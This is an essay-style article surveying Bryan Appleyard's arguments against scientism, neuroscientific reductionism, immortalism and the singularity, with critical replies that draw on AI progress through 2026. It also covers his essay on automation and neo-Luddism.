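# Bryan Appleyard on the singularity, transhumanism and superintelligence

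## Appleyard's career and his case that people are not machines

Bryan Appleyard (born 1951) is a British author and longtime Sunday Times journalist who writes about science, technology and the arts. Since 1992 he has argued that scientists and technologists claim more than they can deliver, and that people lose something of themselves when they think of human beings as machines. His targets have included cosmologists, geneticists, neuroscientists, and the engineers and forecasters who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake the human mind.

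Appleyard wrote about finance and the arts before he turned to science. According to his literary agency's biography, RCW's *Bryan Appleyard*, he worked at The Times until 1984, first on financial news and then as deputy arts editor. The British Press Awards have honoured him three times for his features and once for his interviews, and in 2019 he received a CBE for his work in journalism and the arts. His early books include a biography of the architect Richard Rogers (1986) and *The Pleasures of Peace* (1989), on art in postwar Britain. He later wrote *Understanding the Present* (1992), on science; *How to Live Forever or Die Trying* (2007), on the pursuit of immortality; *The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky* (2011), on the mind and those who oversimplify it; and *The Car* (2022). He also worked with the scientist James Lovelock on *Novacene* (2019), a book that welcomes machine successors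 to humanity. His background in the arts matters to his science writing because his main evidence that people exceed machines comes from poems, novels and pictures.

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The singularity is a predicted moment when self-improving machines become too advanced for humans to understand; the inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045. In *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence*, Appleyard (2014) describes such a machine as the last one people will ever build, since it could redesign itself and do everything else they need. It might cure people of every illness, copy their minds into itself, or kill them. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death.

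Scientism, the last of the four, is the belief that science is the only real knowledge and can answer every question worth asking. *The Folly of Scientism*, in The New Atlantis, cites the chemist Peter Atkins as a forthright example because he wrote in 1995 of the "universal competence" of science. A person can practise and trust science without believing this. Much of Appleyard's case depends on whether a whole society can keep science separate from scientism.

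### What people lost to science

*Understanding the Present: Science and the Soul of Modern Man* begins by separating science from technology. People farmed, smelted metal and built wheels for thousands of years, but Appleyard does not count this as science because it did not disturb their idea of their place in the world. Leonard Antal, in *Understanding The Present*, explains Appleyard's argument that medieval Europeans could still believe they lived at the centre of a creation whose God loved them. Thomas Aquinas had joined Aristotle's physics to Christian doctrine, so one system explained both how the heavens moved and how people ought to live.

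The break came in 1609, when Galileo looked through a telescope and "invented the modern", as Appleyard puts it in a phrase quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Understanding the Present*. Newton completed a picture of the universe as a mechanism that runs by laws with no moral content. Descartes, Darwin and Freud extended this way of thinking to the study of people. Bob Fitter, in his sympathetic 1995 review *Undermining the Present?*, says Appleyard is troubled that people gave up a system that offered both physical explanation and moral guidance for one that offers only physical explanation, though it does so astoundingly well.

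They accepted this bargain, Appleyard argues, because science works. Its predictions come true and its applications make people rich, so they came to measure every other kind of knowledge against it. He regards this as a trick, because scientists begin by saying that they can answer only certain kinds of question and end by treating those as the only legitimate ones. In a 1997 review, reprinted in Worthy Read's *Understanding the Present* (2005), Scott London quotes Appleyard's verdict that science is "a form of mysticism", unusually good at setting problems that only science can solve.

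Appleyard then extends the argument to politics. Scientists hold every result provisionally, ready to drop it when a better one arrives. Appleyard thinks citizens of liberal democracies have learned to hold their moral convictions in the same way, so public argument ends in "We agree to differ" and values count as mere opinions. Meanwhile, hard moral questions become more common. In Antal's example, science makes abortion accessible but provides no guidance on it.

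Appleyard then rejects the obvious replacements. He sees environmentalism as good housekeeping, which nobody gives up a life for. He argues that orthodox religion has been in retreat for three centuries, and that liberal theologians who make peace with science only pretend the conflict has gone away. He is equally critical of writers such as the physicist Fritjof Capra, who found Eastern mysticism in quantum theory. He objects that physicists revise their theories, so a faith built on current physics will fail when the physics changes. Anthony Campbell (2000), though critical of Appleyard, grants him that point in *Science and the Soul of Modern Man*.

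Appleyard wants people to "humble" science, which means continuing to use it but no longer treating it as the judge of everything else. Fitter traces the idea to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: science is one of the games that people play, and human life is the sum of those games. Appleyard promises that once people see this, they will be "free to celebrate our selves again". His main example is consciousness. According to Kirkus Reviews, he holds that science cannot understand self-consciousness or the soul, although people's own experience suggests that they may have both. For the same reason, he was already wary in 1992 of researchers who hoped to build conscious machines.

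### Hacking and the other critics

The book became a bestseller in England and angered scientists. Science Musings' *Is science really necessary* recounts that the editors of Nature called it "dangerous" and an "assault upon reason". The geneticist Steve Jones, in *Barbaric scientist*, a letter to The Independent, called it "remarkably silly". But James Lovelock was an early admirer, and in an advertisement in the back matter of the *British Journal for the History of Science* (1992) he agrees with much of what Appleyard says about scientists.

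The philosopher Ian Hacking (1992) begins *His Father The Engineer*, his review for the London Review of Books, with the public standing of science, and his account fits poorly with Appleyard's premise. Hacking finds widespread distrust of science in the rich English-speaking countries. Governments and companies still spend lavishly on research, but students are scarce. He tells of a young graduate who visited a large laboratory in Berkeley and found no native English speaker below the rank of manager. Among older people he sees growing scepticism, from sociologists who argue that scientists construct their facts socially, feminists who find a patriarchal vision imposed on nature, and readers drawn to Heidegger's attack on technology. None of this alarms him much, because research has moved around the globe before and the engineering school near him turns away most of its applicants.

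If the young avoid science and the learned doubt it, as Hacking reports, then science can hardly be the sole arbiter of truth in those countries. Campbell adds a survey in which 69 per cent of British people said they believed in the soul and 25 per cent did not, so that belief has largely survived four centuries of science. But none of this answers Appleyard's philosophical complaint, because a student can shun physics and still assume that a claim nobody can measure is only an opinion. The crowded engineering school may even help Appleyard, since it suggests that people want the products of science whatever they think of its picture of them. Hacking's calm about who staffs the laboratories answers a worry about recruitment, but Appleyard's worry would remain even if every laboratory were full.

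Other objections are stronger. Campbell repeats an exchange in which Appleyard put his case to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who agreed that the universe might be "bleak, cold, and empty" and added, "But so what?" The reply is fair, because Appleyard shows at most that the scientific picture is painful, and it could still be accurate.

Appleyard's cure is also hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. He insists that science contradicts religion as flatly as Judaism contradicts Islam. Two doctrines can contradict each other only if both make claims about the same things. Yet his remedy treats science as one convention among several, each with its own questions, so a physicist and a priest need not be disagreeing. Fitter notices this difficulty but forgives it because everyone has to live with it. Campbell, who is less patient, finds that the remedy comes down to "culture", a word that Appleyard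 admits tends towards vagueness, and at that point he can no longer follow the argument. Antal worries that a society that prizes moral unity this highly would tend towards separate cultural blocs and "democracies without dissent".

### Machine-readable people

Nineteen years later Appleyard chose a more concrete target. In *The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky*, titled after an Emily Dickinson poem, he argues that people now simplify themselves to suit their machines. In his phrase, given in the publisher Hachette's summary, people become "machine readable". His plainest example is the telephone menu. It accepts only a handful of options, so a caller whose problem has its own history and oddities has to cut it down to fit one of them. Similarly, a social network stores a person as a list of purchases and preferences.

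Appleyard sees the same reduction in science, where some scientists tell people that they are "simply" the products of evolution, and some neuroscientists, encouraged by brain scanners, believe that they have nearly solved the problem of the mind. He interviewed several of them and lay in an MRI machine for their experiments. He gives the 2008 financial crisis as another example, arguing that mathematically gifted young traders mistook their equations for an understanding of the market. He contrasts all of these views with art and literature, in which people can see themselves "in ways that machines never can".

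The point about telephone menus is good but partly dated. Callers had to adapt to the menus because the machines were too crude to adapt to callers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT accepts ordinary language, including digressions, and replies in the same way. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that it was as if an alien had appeared that could communicate "in an eerily human way". The complaint about social networks has aged better because it concerns what companies choose to record about people, which more fluent machines do not change.

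Reviews of the book were mostly favourable. The Nile, a bookseller, quotes two of them on its page *The Brain is Wider Than the Sky by Bryan Appleyard*. The sociologist Steve Fuller calls the book "literate and sensitive", and James McConnachie, writing in Appleyard's own newspaper, calls it an acerbic exposé of the computer age's empty promise. The most useful review is by Anthony Daniels (2011), a doctor who largely agrees with Appleyard. In *The Brain is Wider Than the Sky by Bryan Appleyard*, Daniels observes that Appleyard ends where he began, convinced that people are no nearer to understanding themselves, that they never will be, and that it would be horrific if they were. Daniels finds the book diffuse and suspects that its theme was not altogether clear even to Appleyard.

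Daniels shares Appleyard's opinion but distrusts his confidence in it. He recalls that Lord Kelvin declared physics more or less finished just before its greatest advances in a century. Sir John Erichsen said the same of surgery shortly before antisepsis transformed it, and Lord Moynihan, another eminent surgeon, repeated the mistake fifty years later. Heavier-than-air flight also might have been impossible, but people found a way after a long search. These cases show how poorly experts have judged the limits of their own fields, though not that anyone will explain the mind. Appleyard is relying on something weaker, an outsider's sense of the limits of somebody else's field. Success would be horrific, which is a reason to hope that neuroscientists fail but not evidence that they will.

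### Who is deluded?

Appleyard made his most compact case against neuroscience in an April 2014 essay for the New Statesman. He spends most of the essay attacking professional forecasters, but near the end he turns to two claims that he says neuroscientists now make routinely: that the conscious self is an illusion, and that nobody has free will. He answers the first by asking, if the self is an illusion, "who is being deluded?"

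The question resembles an old and respected argument by Descartes, who said he could not doubt his own existence because doubting takes a doubter. It is odd for Appleyard to argue this way, since in a 1992 book he had blamed Descartes for giving science its philosophy. The same book also praised the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which surprised Campbell. Dennett was a firm opponent of Descartes and one of the best-known defenders of the view that the self is a kind of fiction.

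A defender of that view would answer Appleyard's question about who is deluded by saying that the person is, meaning the whole organism. An illusion needs something that gets things wrong, and a human being can do that without a second person inside. The defender denies only that there is a single inner owner of experience, over and above the brain's many processes, who watches what comes in and issues orders. This is a narrower claim than Appleyard's question assumes. The brain keeps a simplified model of its own activity, and such an owner appears in that model. Dennett compared this owner to a centre of gravity, which is indispensable for predicting how a chair will tip but can't be found by taking the chair apart.

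That reply is enough to defeat a one-line dismissal. It works less well against a sceptic who says that conscious experience is itself an illusion. Even then, if a pain only seems to hurt, that seeming looks very much like the experience the sceptic calls unreal. Philosophers such as Keith Frankish answer that the seeming is a judgement the brain makes about itself, with no inner feeling behind it. Many other philosophers find this incredible. Appleyard's question has force in this debate but cannot settle it.

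He does better on free will. He quotes Patrick Haggard of University College London, who said that a neuroscientist has "got to be a determinist", because the brain obeys physical laws and a person in identical circumstances could not have acted otherwise. Appleyard answers that the evidence is dubious or misread, and that no experiment could settle the matter while scientists overlook how hard it is to define the terms. He is right about the definitions. Many philosophers, called compatibilists, hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons without compulsion, and a brain that obeys physical laws can do that. Haggard's conclusion follows only from a more demanding definition of free will, which brain scans cannot provide.

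The same point should also have reassured Appleyard, because if the compatibilists are right, a complete physical account of the brain would not undermine free will. He argues instead that the self and free will underlie all human discourse, including science, and that anyone who seriously gave them up would become "a zombie", unintelligible to other people. That may be true, but it would show only that people cannot do without these ideas, which could still be false.

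### Three claims in one

Appleyard makes three claims throughout both books and the essay: that nobody has yet explained the mind, that nobody ever could, and that no machine can do what a mind does. He tends to treat them as one claim, though each needs its own evidence.

Nobody has yet explained the mind, and some neuroscientists say so more bluntly than Appleyard does. Doris Tsao of the University of California, Berkeley, known for decoding how macaque monkeys perceive faces, says that machine learning has taught researchers more about the essence of intelligence than a century of discoveries in neuroscience. She is quoted in a New Yorker article by James Somers, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Just a Thought* (2025). Her low estimate of what neuroscience has revealed supports Appleyard, but the credit she gives machine learning is awkward for his case that people are not machines.

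Past failures to explain the mind do not show that it can never be explained. Appleyard would need an argument in principle for that. David Chalmers offered a better argument in the 1990s, when he argued that an account of everything the brain does would still leave open why doing it feels like anything. If Chalmers is right, physical explanation may never account for experience, but his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do.

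Even if the mind were a permanent mystery, it would not follow that no machine can do what a mind does. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The engineers behind today's chatbots had no theory of the mind to copy; they trained networks on enormous quantities of text and found out afterwards what the networks could do. Appleyard wrote in the New Statesman essay that "we are nowhere near creating a thinking machine". If thinking means answering questions, writing essays and working through problems, he was wrong, because ChatGPT appeared eight years later and could do all three.

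If thinking means having an inner life, whether machines can think is still an open question, though people on both sides answer it with great confidence. The journalist Mathew Ingram describes a recent Atlantic essay in which the science-fiction author Ted Chiang calls it "absurd" even to discuss whether AI is conscious. When a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient, the philosopher Regina Rini thought he was mistaken but defended him from ridicule. The Point reports that she argued anyone who does not place consciousness in an immaterial soul should concede that a machine could one day have it.

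Most critics of AI would rather not face that choice, but Appleyard had in effect already made it. Publishers Weekly's *Understanding the Present* (1993) describes him as arguing for the primacy of the human soul. An immaterial soul would give him a principled reason to say that no machine will ever have a mind. He would then have to defend the soul itself, and his evidence for it, offered in 1992, is people's own inner sense that they may have one.

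## The singularity as a religion of escape from death

For most of history, people who hoped to escape death relied on an immortal soul. In *How to Live Forever or Die Trying* (2007), Appleyard reports on people who rely on medicine instead. In *Death, be not proud*, William Leith (2007) writes that he expected from the cover that the book would make fun of mad scientists, but he found it serious and frightening.

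The campaigners in it include Bruce Klein of the Immortality Institute, who wants to conquer "involuntary death". He calls it a silent tsunami because 100,000 people die every day and nobody treats it as an emergency. Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist in Cambridge, treats ageing as an engineering problem and hopes to repair the body's damage as it builds up. Appleyard also visited Tom Kirkwood, a biologist who studies why animals age. Kurzweil appears too, complaining that nature is "dramatically suboptimal", but Leith does not report that Appleyard met him. Appleyard does not mention a meeting either when he attacks Kurzweil in his 2014 New Statesman essay. He spoke to Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts in San Diego, for that essay.

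Appleyard rules out true immortality, since a person with a perfect body can still die in a car crash. The goal he takes seriously is "medical immortality", in which bodies stop wearing out but accidents continue. The scientist Steven Austad calculated how long people would then live. People are least likely to die at 11, after the dangers of early childhood and before the body starts to decline. If everyone kept an 11-year-old's risk of death for good, they would live 1,200 years on average. That corresponds to a yearly chance of dying of about one in 1,200, and half would be dead by roughly age 830.

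Kirkwood's work suggests why some people think we could escape death. Predators and other outside forces kill most wild animals young. A mutation that kept an old body in good repair would help very few of them, so natural selection does not favour it. Nor does selection favour a built-in timer that kills the old. If Kirkwood is right, bodies fail because damage accumulates, or as Appleyard puts it, "we do not die, we are killed", and somebody might learn to repair the damage.

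The optimists hope for an "escape velocity", at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. People could then keep postponing death without waiting for a complete cure. Actual progress has been much slower. From about 1840 to 2000, life expectancy at birth in the world's longest-lived countries rose by roughly three months a year, and much of that gain came from saving children.

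Appleyard then imagines that the optimists succeed. Marriages would last for centuries. A woman looking back on what she did a thousand years earlier might wonder whether she was still the same person. Compound interest would make the old so rich that the young could not compete, and a criminal with centuries ahead might shrug off a twenty-year sentence. He pictures a retirement home whose ancient residents look to be in their late twenties and sit "staring vacantly at nothing in particular". According to the Goodreads page for *How to Live Forever or Die Trying*, he asks whether people would still fall in love, have children or be human.

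Several of these are more problems for governments to solve than objections to long life. A wealth tax could deal with compound interest, and courts could lengthen sentences. Criminals would also have more to lose, since being shot dead by police would deprive them of centuries of life. Boredom and the loss of meaning are harder to fix by law. Appleyard quotes the poet Octavio Paz, who wrote that a civilisation that denies death "ends by denying life".

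Immortalists call people who think like this "deathists." Steven Poole (2017), in *No end in sight*, explains that a deathist believes life has meaning only because it ends, and he doubts that someone facing a murderer would agree. The example is a little unfair, because a person can think every life should end and still object to murder. But Klein was arguing against involuntary death. Anyone who tired of life after 600 years could still choose to die, so the vacant retirement home is a poor reason for everyone else to die at eighty.

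Reviewers disagreed about whether any of this was worth taking seriously. Leith found the science "scarily plausible". Alexander Waugh, in *On and On and On*, called the account "phenomenally interesting" and suggested that few people really want to live for ever, though they find death just as distasteful. Steve Connor (2007), in *How to Live Forever or Die Trying, by Bryan Appleyard*, thought Appleyard had been taken in by a fringe. Connor, the science editor of The Independent, pointed out that 28 scientists had signed a letter in 2005 saying that plans to engineer away ageing did not have "the remotest chance of success". He also objected that Appleyard made de Grey the book's main figure even though de Grey's methods had not lengthened the life of any organism.

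Connor also attacks the analogy between repairing humans and repairing cars. Mechanics can keep an old car going indefinitely by replacing its parts, and Appleyard writes that to deny the same of humans "is to imply that there is something special about them". This is startling, because he had spent fifteen years insisting that there is. He may have been stating the immortalists' reasoning rather than his own. Connor treats it as Appleyard's own view and replies that each cell is millions of times more complex than a car, and that any one of billions can turn cancerous and kill the whole body. That is a good reason to expect repair to be very hard, but it does not make repair impossible.

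### The Rapture for geeks

According to Connor, the 2007 book describes scientism as a religion that offers immortality, as older religions promise life after death. In 2014 Appleyard made the same charge against the singularity, this time mockingly. Google had hired Kurzweil to work on machine learning, and Appleyard doubted that "a religious fanatic" was the right man for the job. He had earlier refused to review Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* because he thought it plainly silly.

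Appleyard compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some American Christians believe God will take the blessed up to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer through the Tribulation. In his version of the singularity, the blessed are engineers who build an intelligent computer that gives them eternal life, either in their own bodies or by uploading their minds. Believers in both expect the event soon. One transhumanist group, the Terasem Movement, has a creed that includes the lines "Death is optional. God is technological." Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, had made the comparison before Appleyard. Kushner, in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, quotes him calling the singularity "a new religion", and a kooky one.

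The singularity does resemble the Rapture, but only partly. Kurzweil proposes a mechanism and a date for the singularity, so observers can check progress towards it, which nobody can do with the Rapture. And by Appleyard's own account, the machine might kill everyone, including believers, whereas the Rapture is supposed to save the faithful.

Stephen Cave says in *AI vs IQ*, his review of an essay collection with a preface by Appleyard, that he used to be a sceptic for much the same reason. The singularity reminded him of St Paul's promise that the mortal would put on immortality. He changed his mind because people can project ancient fantasies onto something that then happens, as they did with flight, which humans dreamed of for thousands of years before achieving it.

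Flight is only one case, and people have also dreamed for centuries of perpetual motion. But one counterexample is enough, because Appleyard needs to get from "this belief has a religious shape" to "this belief is false". The comparison does justify some suspicion of the believers' judgement. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045. Kushner describes him at 61 taking 150 pills a day to live until machines can stop him ageing, and a date just within his reach is convenient for him. That is a reason to examine his argument closely, but the central argument does not mention immortality, and people can judge it whether or not they fear death. As Cave summarises it from David Chalmers, people may one day build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It could then design a better one still, and the improvements would come faster and faster in an "intelligence explosion".

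Appleyard's use of "religion" as a reproach is also odd, because in 1992 he complained that science had driven religion out. He gives two reasons for treating this faith differently. Its adherents hide it behind an analysis that "the gullible might mistake for science", and unlike most traditional religions, it "does not exalt humanity but instead seeks its destruction". The second reason is a moral objection, which would still apply, and be far more urgent, if the machine turned out to be possible.

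### The record of the futurologists

Another of Appleyard's arguments that the singularity will not come is the poor record of futurologists, whom he describes in the New Statesman as "almost always wrong". The critic Clive James called a failed prediction a "Hermie", after the cold war strategist Herman Kahn, though Appleyard admits that this was slightly unfair to Kahn, who foresaw mobile phones. Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky said in 1967 that most of the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation.

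Appleyard dates Simon's prediction to 1956, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, dates it to 1965. The later date moves the deadline from 1976 to 1985, and the prediction had not come true by either year.

Ehrlich is an awkward example for a sceptic about technology, because he went wrong largely by expecting too little of it. New crop varieties and fertiliser fed many of the people he had given up on. The AI pioneers sometimes predicted things that did happen, but later than they expected. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine, until IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997. A list of missed deadlines is good evidence that forecasters are overconfident about timing, but weak evidence that the predicted events will never happen. Appleyard's list of incorrect predictions is also selective,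 since it leaves out the correct ones and the sceptics who said "never" and were wrong.

Appleyard's explanation for the errors is plausible: there is "money and faith" in futurology. He describes an astrophysicist who gave a donor an excellent pitch but got no money because the donor wanted someone "more like Malcolm Gladwell", the author of popular books on big ideas. If donors and audiences pay for excitement, forecasters should tend to promise too much.

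Recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Todd had been more bullish than most, and expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one, on the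 equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

The results also count against Appleyard's point about money. The heads of AI companies had the most to gain from exaggeration, but Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

Todd's comparison covers a short period and things that are easy to count. It doesn't support 2045 as the date when death ends, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far. But it undermines this part of Appleyard's case, because a forecaster who is usually wrong may be too cautious. Appleyard made a forecast of his own in 2014, when he wrote that, "judging by past futurologies", neither the singularity nor the neuroscientists' plans were likely to come about.

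### Chips and thinking machines

Appleyard's other argument against the singularity is about hardware. Believers say that technology improves exponentially, but he says their only model for this is the growth in the power of computer chips. Even if that growth continues, he sees "no reason to think it will lead to real machine intelligence". He quotes Andrew Blake, then head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, who said there was no scientific basis for any of it.

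Kurzweil does rely heavily on chips. *THE PROPHET*, in The New Republic, puts the growth he has tracked at a 20-quadrillion-fold increase in computing power over 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months. Appleyard was right that this alone proves nothing about thought, since a calculator that runs a million times faster is still a calculator. Kurzweil also needed a method that could turn speed into ability, and by 2014 a good candidate existed. In 2012, a neural network trained on two graphics cards had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers later found that such networks kept improving with more computing power and data, and better chips made that scaling practical.

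Appleyard's 2014 remark that a thinking machine was nowhere near was already doubtful when ChatGPT appeared, and it looks more doubtful now. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the count of primes up to a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

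MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. When a human colleague makes a crucial suggestion on a problem that has defeated mathematicians for 167 years, people call that thinking, so a sceptic who says Alpöge did the thinking is holding Claude to a different standard. By the standard applied to people, what was "nowhere near" arrived within twelve years.

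Chips are no longer the only model for accelerating progress. METR, an outside evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As Ben Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with the research.

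So machines are now helping to build better machines, which is the first step in the argument that Cave describes. This is still far from an intelligence explosion, which would require each generation of models to speed up work on the next by enough to keep the pace rising. METR's estimate covers only about a year, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Even so, an outside evaluator has now measured some accelerating progress towards such a machine, an idea that Appleyard called "absurd".

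There has been no such progress towards escaping death. Nobody has uploaded a person or stopped one from ageing, and a proof about prime numbers does not obviously bring either closer. People who look forward to the singularity mainly as a way to live for ever still have to take it on faith, so the comparison with the Rapture fits them as well as it did in 2014.

### Machines that only seem clever

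Appleyard takes his last argument from Lanier. In 2011 Watson, an IBM computer, won the American television quiz Jeopardy!, and IBM advertised it as a breakthrough for AI. Lanier said Watson was just "a new phrase-based search engine". He thinks such advertising makes people overrate the machine and encourages them to think of one another "more and more as computers". Appleyard concludes that people could make the singularity more likely by stupefying themselves, until "even dumb computers will seem intelligent".

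This no longer explains why machines look clever. A Lean checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, whatever people think of themselves. People also often raise their standards when a machine succeeds. Many once saw chess as a test of intelligence, but decided after Deep Blue's victory that it was mostly calculation.

Lanier's worry about how people see themselves does not depend on the machines being stupid. Appleyard offers no evidence that people have come to think of themselves as computers, so for now the worry is a guess about the culture. But it may be a better guess today than in 2014, when anyone who felt inferior to Watson could see its limits by asking it for something other than quiz answers. A student who stops writing her own essays because she assumes that a chatbot thinks better than she does is doing what Lanier feared, even if she is right.

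## Jobs, power and the new Luddites

In August 2014, four months after he attacked the singularity, Appleyard made a separate case against automation, based on the point that a machine can take someone's job without being able to think. *The new Luddites* (Appleyard, 2014) begins with jobs that machines were already doing. Cashpoints had replaced bank tellers, and self-service checkouts were replacing supermarket staff. Appleyard expected automation to go much further: robots might nurse the sick, drones might deliver parcels, and software might diagnose illness and do the back-room work of law offices. He called technology "a classless wrecking ball" because it had moved on from blue-collar jobs to white-collar ones.

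### A little worse and much cheaper

Appleyard argues that a machine can replace people who do the job better, provided it is "much, much more cheap[ly]" run. He adapts a saying often credited to the Victorian critic John Ruskin: some robot can make almost anything a little worse and sell it a little cheaper, and people who look only at the price are its "lawful prey". A self-service checkout, for example, is less helpful than a good cashier, but a supermarket will install one if customers put up with it and it saves on wages.

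This argument does not depend on Appleyard's beliefs about minds, because a cashier replaced by an automated checkout loses her job whether or not the machine is conscious. AI's progress since 2014 has damaged his other predictions by making it harder to believe that thinking machines are nowhere near. It has not damaged this argument, since it is now easier to believe that software could do a law clerk's work. If machines come to do some jobs better than people as well as more cheaply, Appleyard will have understated the threat.

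The last line of the essay fits badly with the rest of its argument. Appleyard tells readers who lose their jobs that "at least you can go down feeling and thinking", since computers can do neither. The line is partly a joke, but he has just predicted that software will replace family doctors, who have to think to make a diagnosis. If software can diagnose without thinking, then thinking must mean something more than doing the work, and by his own argument employers will not pay for it. Feeling is different, because some patients may refuse a cheaper machine nurse that feels nothing for them. In jobs like that, low cost may not be enough for machines to replace people, so Appleyard's argument is weaker than he makes it sound.

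### What the Luddites wanted

Appleyard says he hears "Luddite" used as an insult all the time, and he wants to rescue the word. According to legend, Ned Ludd smashed two knitting machines in a rage in 1779. Between 1811 and 1817 English textile workers took his name, burned mills and broke machines. The government sent in the army, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence. The Luddites described their target as "machinery hurtful to Commonality", which need not mean all machinery. The National Archives' *Record revealed* points out that they also sent petitions and wrote to officials.

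Appleyard credits the historian Eric Hobsbawm with the claim that at one time more soldiers were fighting the Luddites than were fighting Napoleon in Spain. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) made a slightly different comparison, between the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites and the smaller army that Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808, three years before the Luddites began.

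The rest of Hobsbawm's article is more useful to Appleyard. Hobsbawm argues that the Luddites of the East Midlands broke frames, old and new, to force wage concessions from their employers, not because they objected to new machinery. He calls this method "collective bargaining by riot". Earlier wreckers in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which only factories could use. Workers who choose their targets like this are objecting to who controls a machine and who gains from it. Appleyard's account, in which new technology threatened the Luddites with unemployment, fits the highly skilled shearmen better than the Midlands knitters.

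Appleyard concedes that the Industrial Revolution went on to create more wealth than anything before it. But he objects to concluding from this that the authorities were right, because that assumes some people must lose their livelihoods so that others can be rich later, an idea in which he detects "a dangerous whiff of totalitarianism". This is a good objection to abandoning those workers, but a country could keep the machines and compensate the people who lose out.

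### Moderate and violent neo-Luddism

Neo-Luddism, in Appleyard's account, grew out of fear of nuclear weapons and later of computers. The critic Neil Postman, a moderate neo-Luddite, argued in 1992 that the Luddites were neither childish nor naive and were defending rights and customs inherited from an older world. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, proposed that people carefully dismantle technologies to learn what their civilisation depends on, and then judge it. Appleyard finds dissidents from inside the industry most useful. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that new technologies might cause human extinction and urged great caution. Jaron Lanier lost faith when downloading destroyed jobs in music, and he asks why anyone should design machines that make things worse.

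Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, is at the violent end of the opposition to technology. His bombs killed three people and injured many more between 1978 and 1995, and his manifesto demanded a worldwide revolution against industrial technology. Appleyard concludes that radical dissent "can become a form of psychosis" and discredit legitimate arguments. Violent and nonviolent critics differ more in their methods than in their fears. In his article, Joy quotes a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto and, while calling his actions murderous, admits to seeing some merit in its reasoning.

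Appleyard is careless about this difference when he turns to the Dark Mountain Project, a British network of writers and artists who advocate "uncivilisation". He cites it as an example of people who have not learned the lesson of the Unabomber, and warns that uncivilising ourselves could kill far more people than Kaczynski ever dreamed of. In a letter that the New Statesman printed beneath the essay, the project's directors, Dougald Hine and Paul Kingsnorth, replied that he had misrepresented them. They said they published two books of new work a year, much of it the "critical engagement" with technology he was calling for. They were right to complain. Abandoning industrial farming might well starve millions, but Appleyard himself says the project pursues uncivilisation "in writing and art".

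The moderate programme is thin. Appleyard wants people to be sceptical of what the makers of machines claim, and more sceptical still of Silicon Valley. He blames the lack of scepticism on a superstition that free markets always bring progress and on the hypnotic appeal of gadgets. His main example of bad thinking is "disruption", Clayton Christensen's theory that newcomers with innovative products undermine established companies. The historian Jill Lepore had found that the theory worked only for selected cases over short periods, and Christensen himself predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would fail. This might help a reader to distrust a sales pitch, but the original Luddites made wage demands, and Appleyard offers nothing to the London Underground ticket staff whose strikes he mentions.

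### Companies that claim the future

Appleyard also thinks predictions can be a way of taking power. In his April essay for the New Statesman, he accuses the big internet companies of a "future land-grab", with Google in the lead. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had written *The New Digital Age* with Jared Cohen. Appleyard reads it as describing a world where nearly everyone has a compulsory digital identity, anyone without one is a terrorist suspect, and politicians have little say. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had told journalists that a law could not be right if it was 50 years old, and suggested setting aside part of the world where regulations would not apply. The investor Peter Thiel was backing the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build floating cities in international waters.

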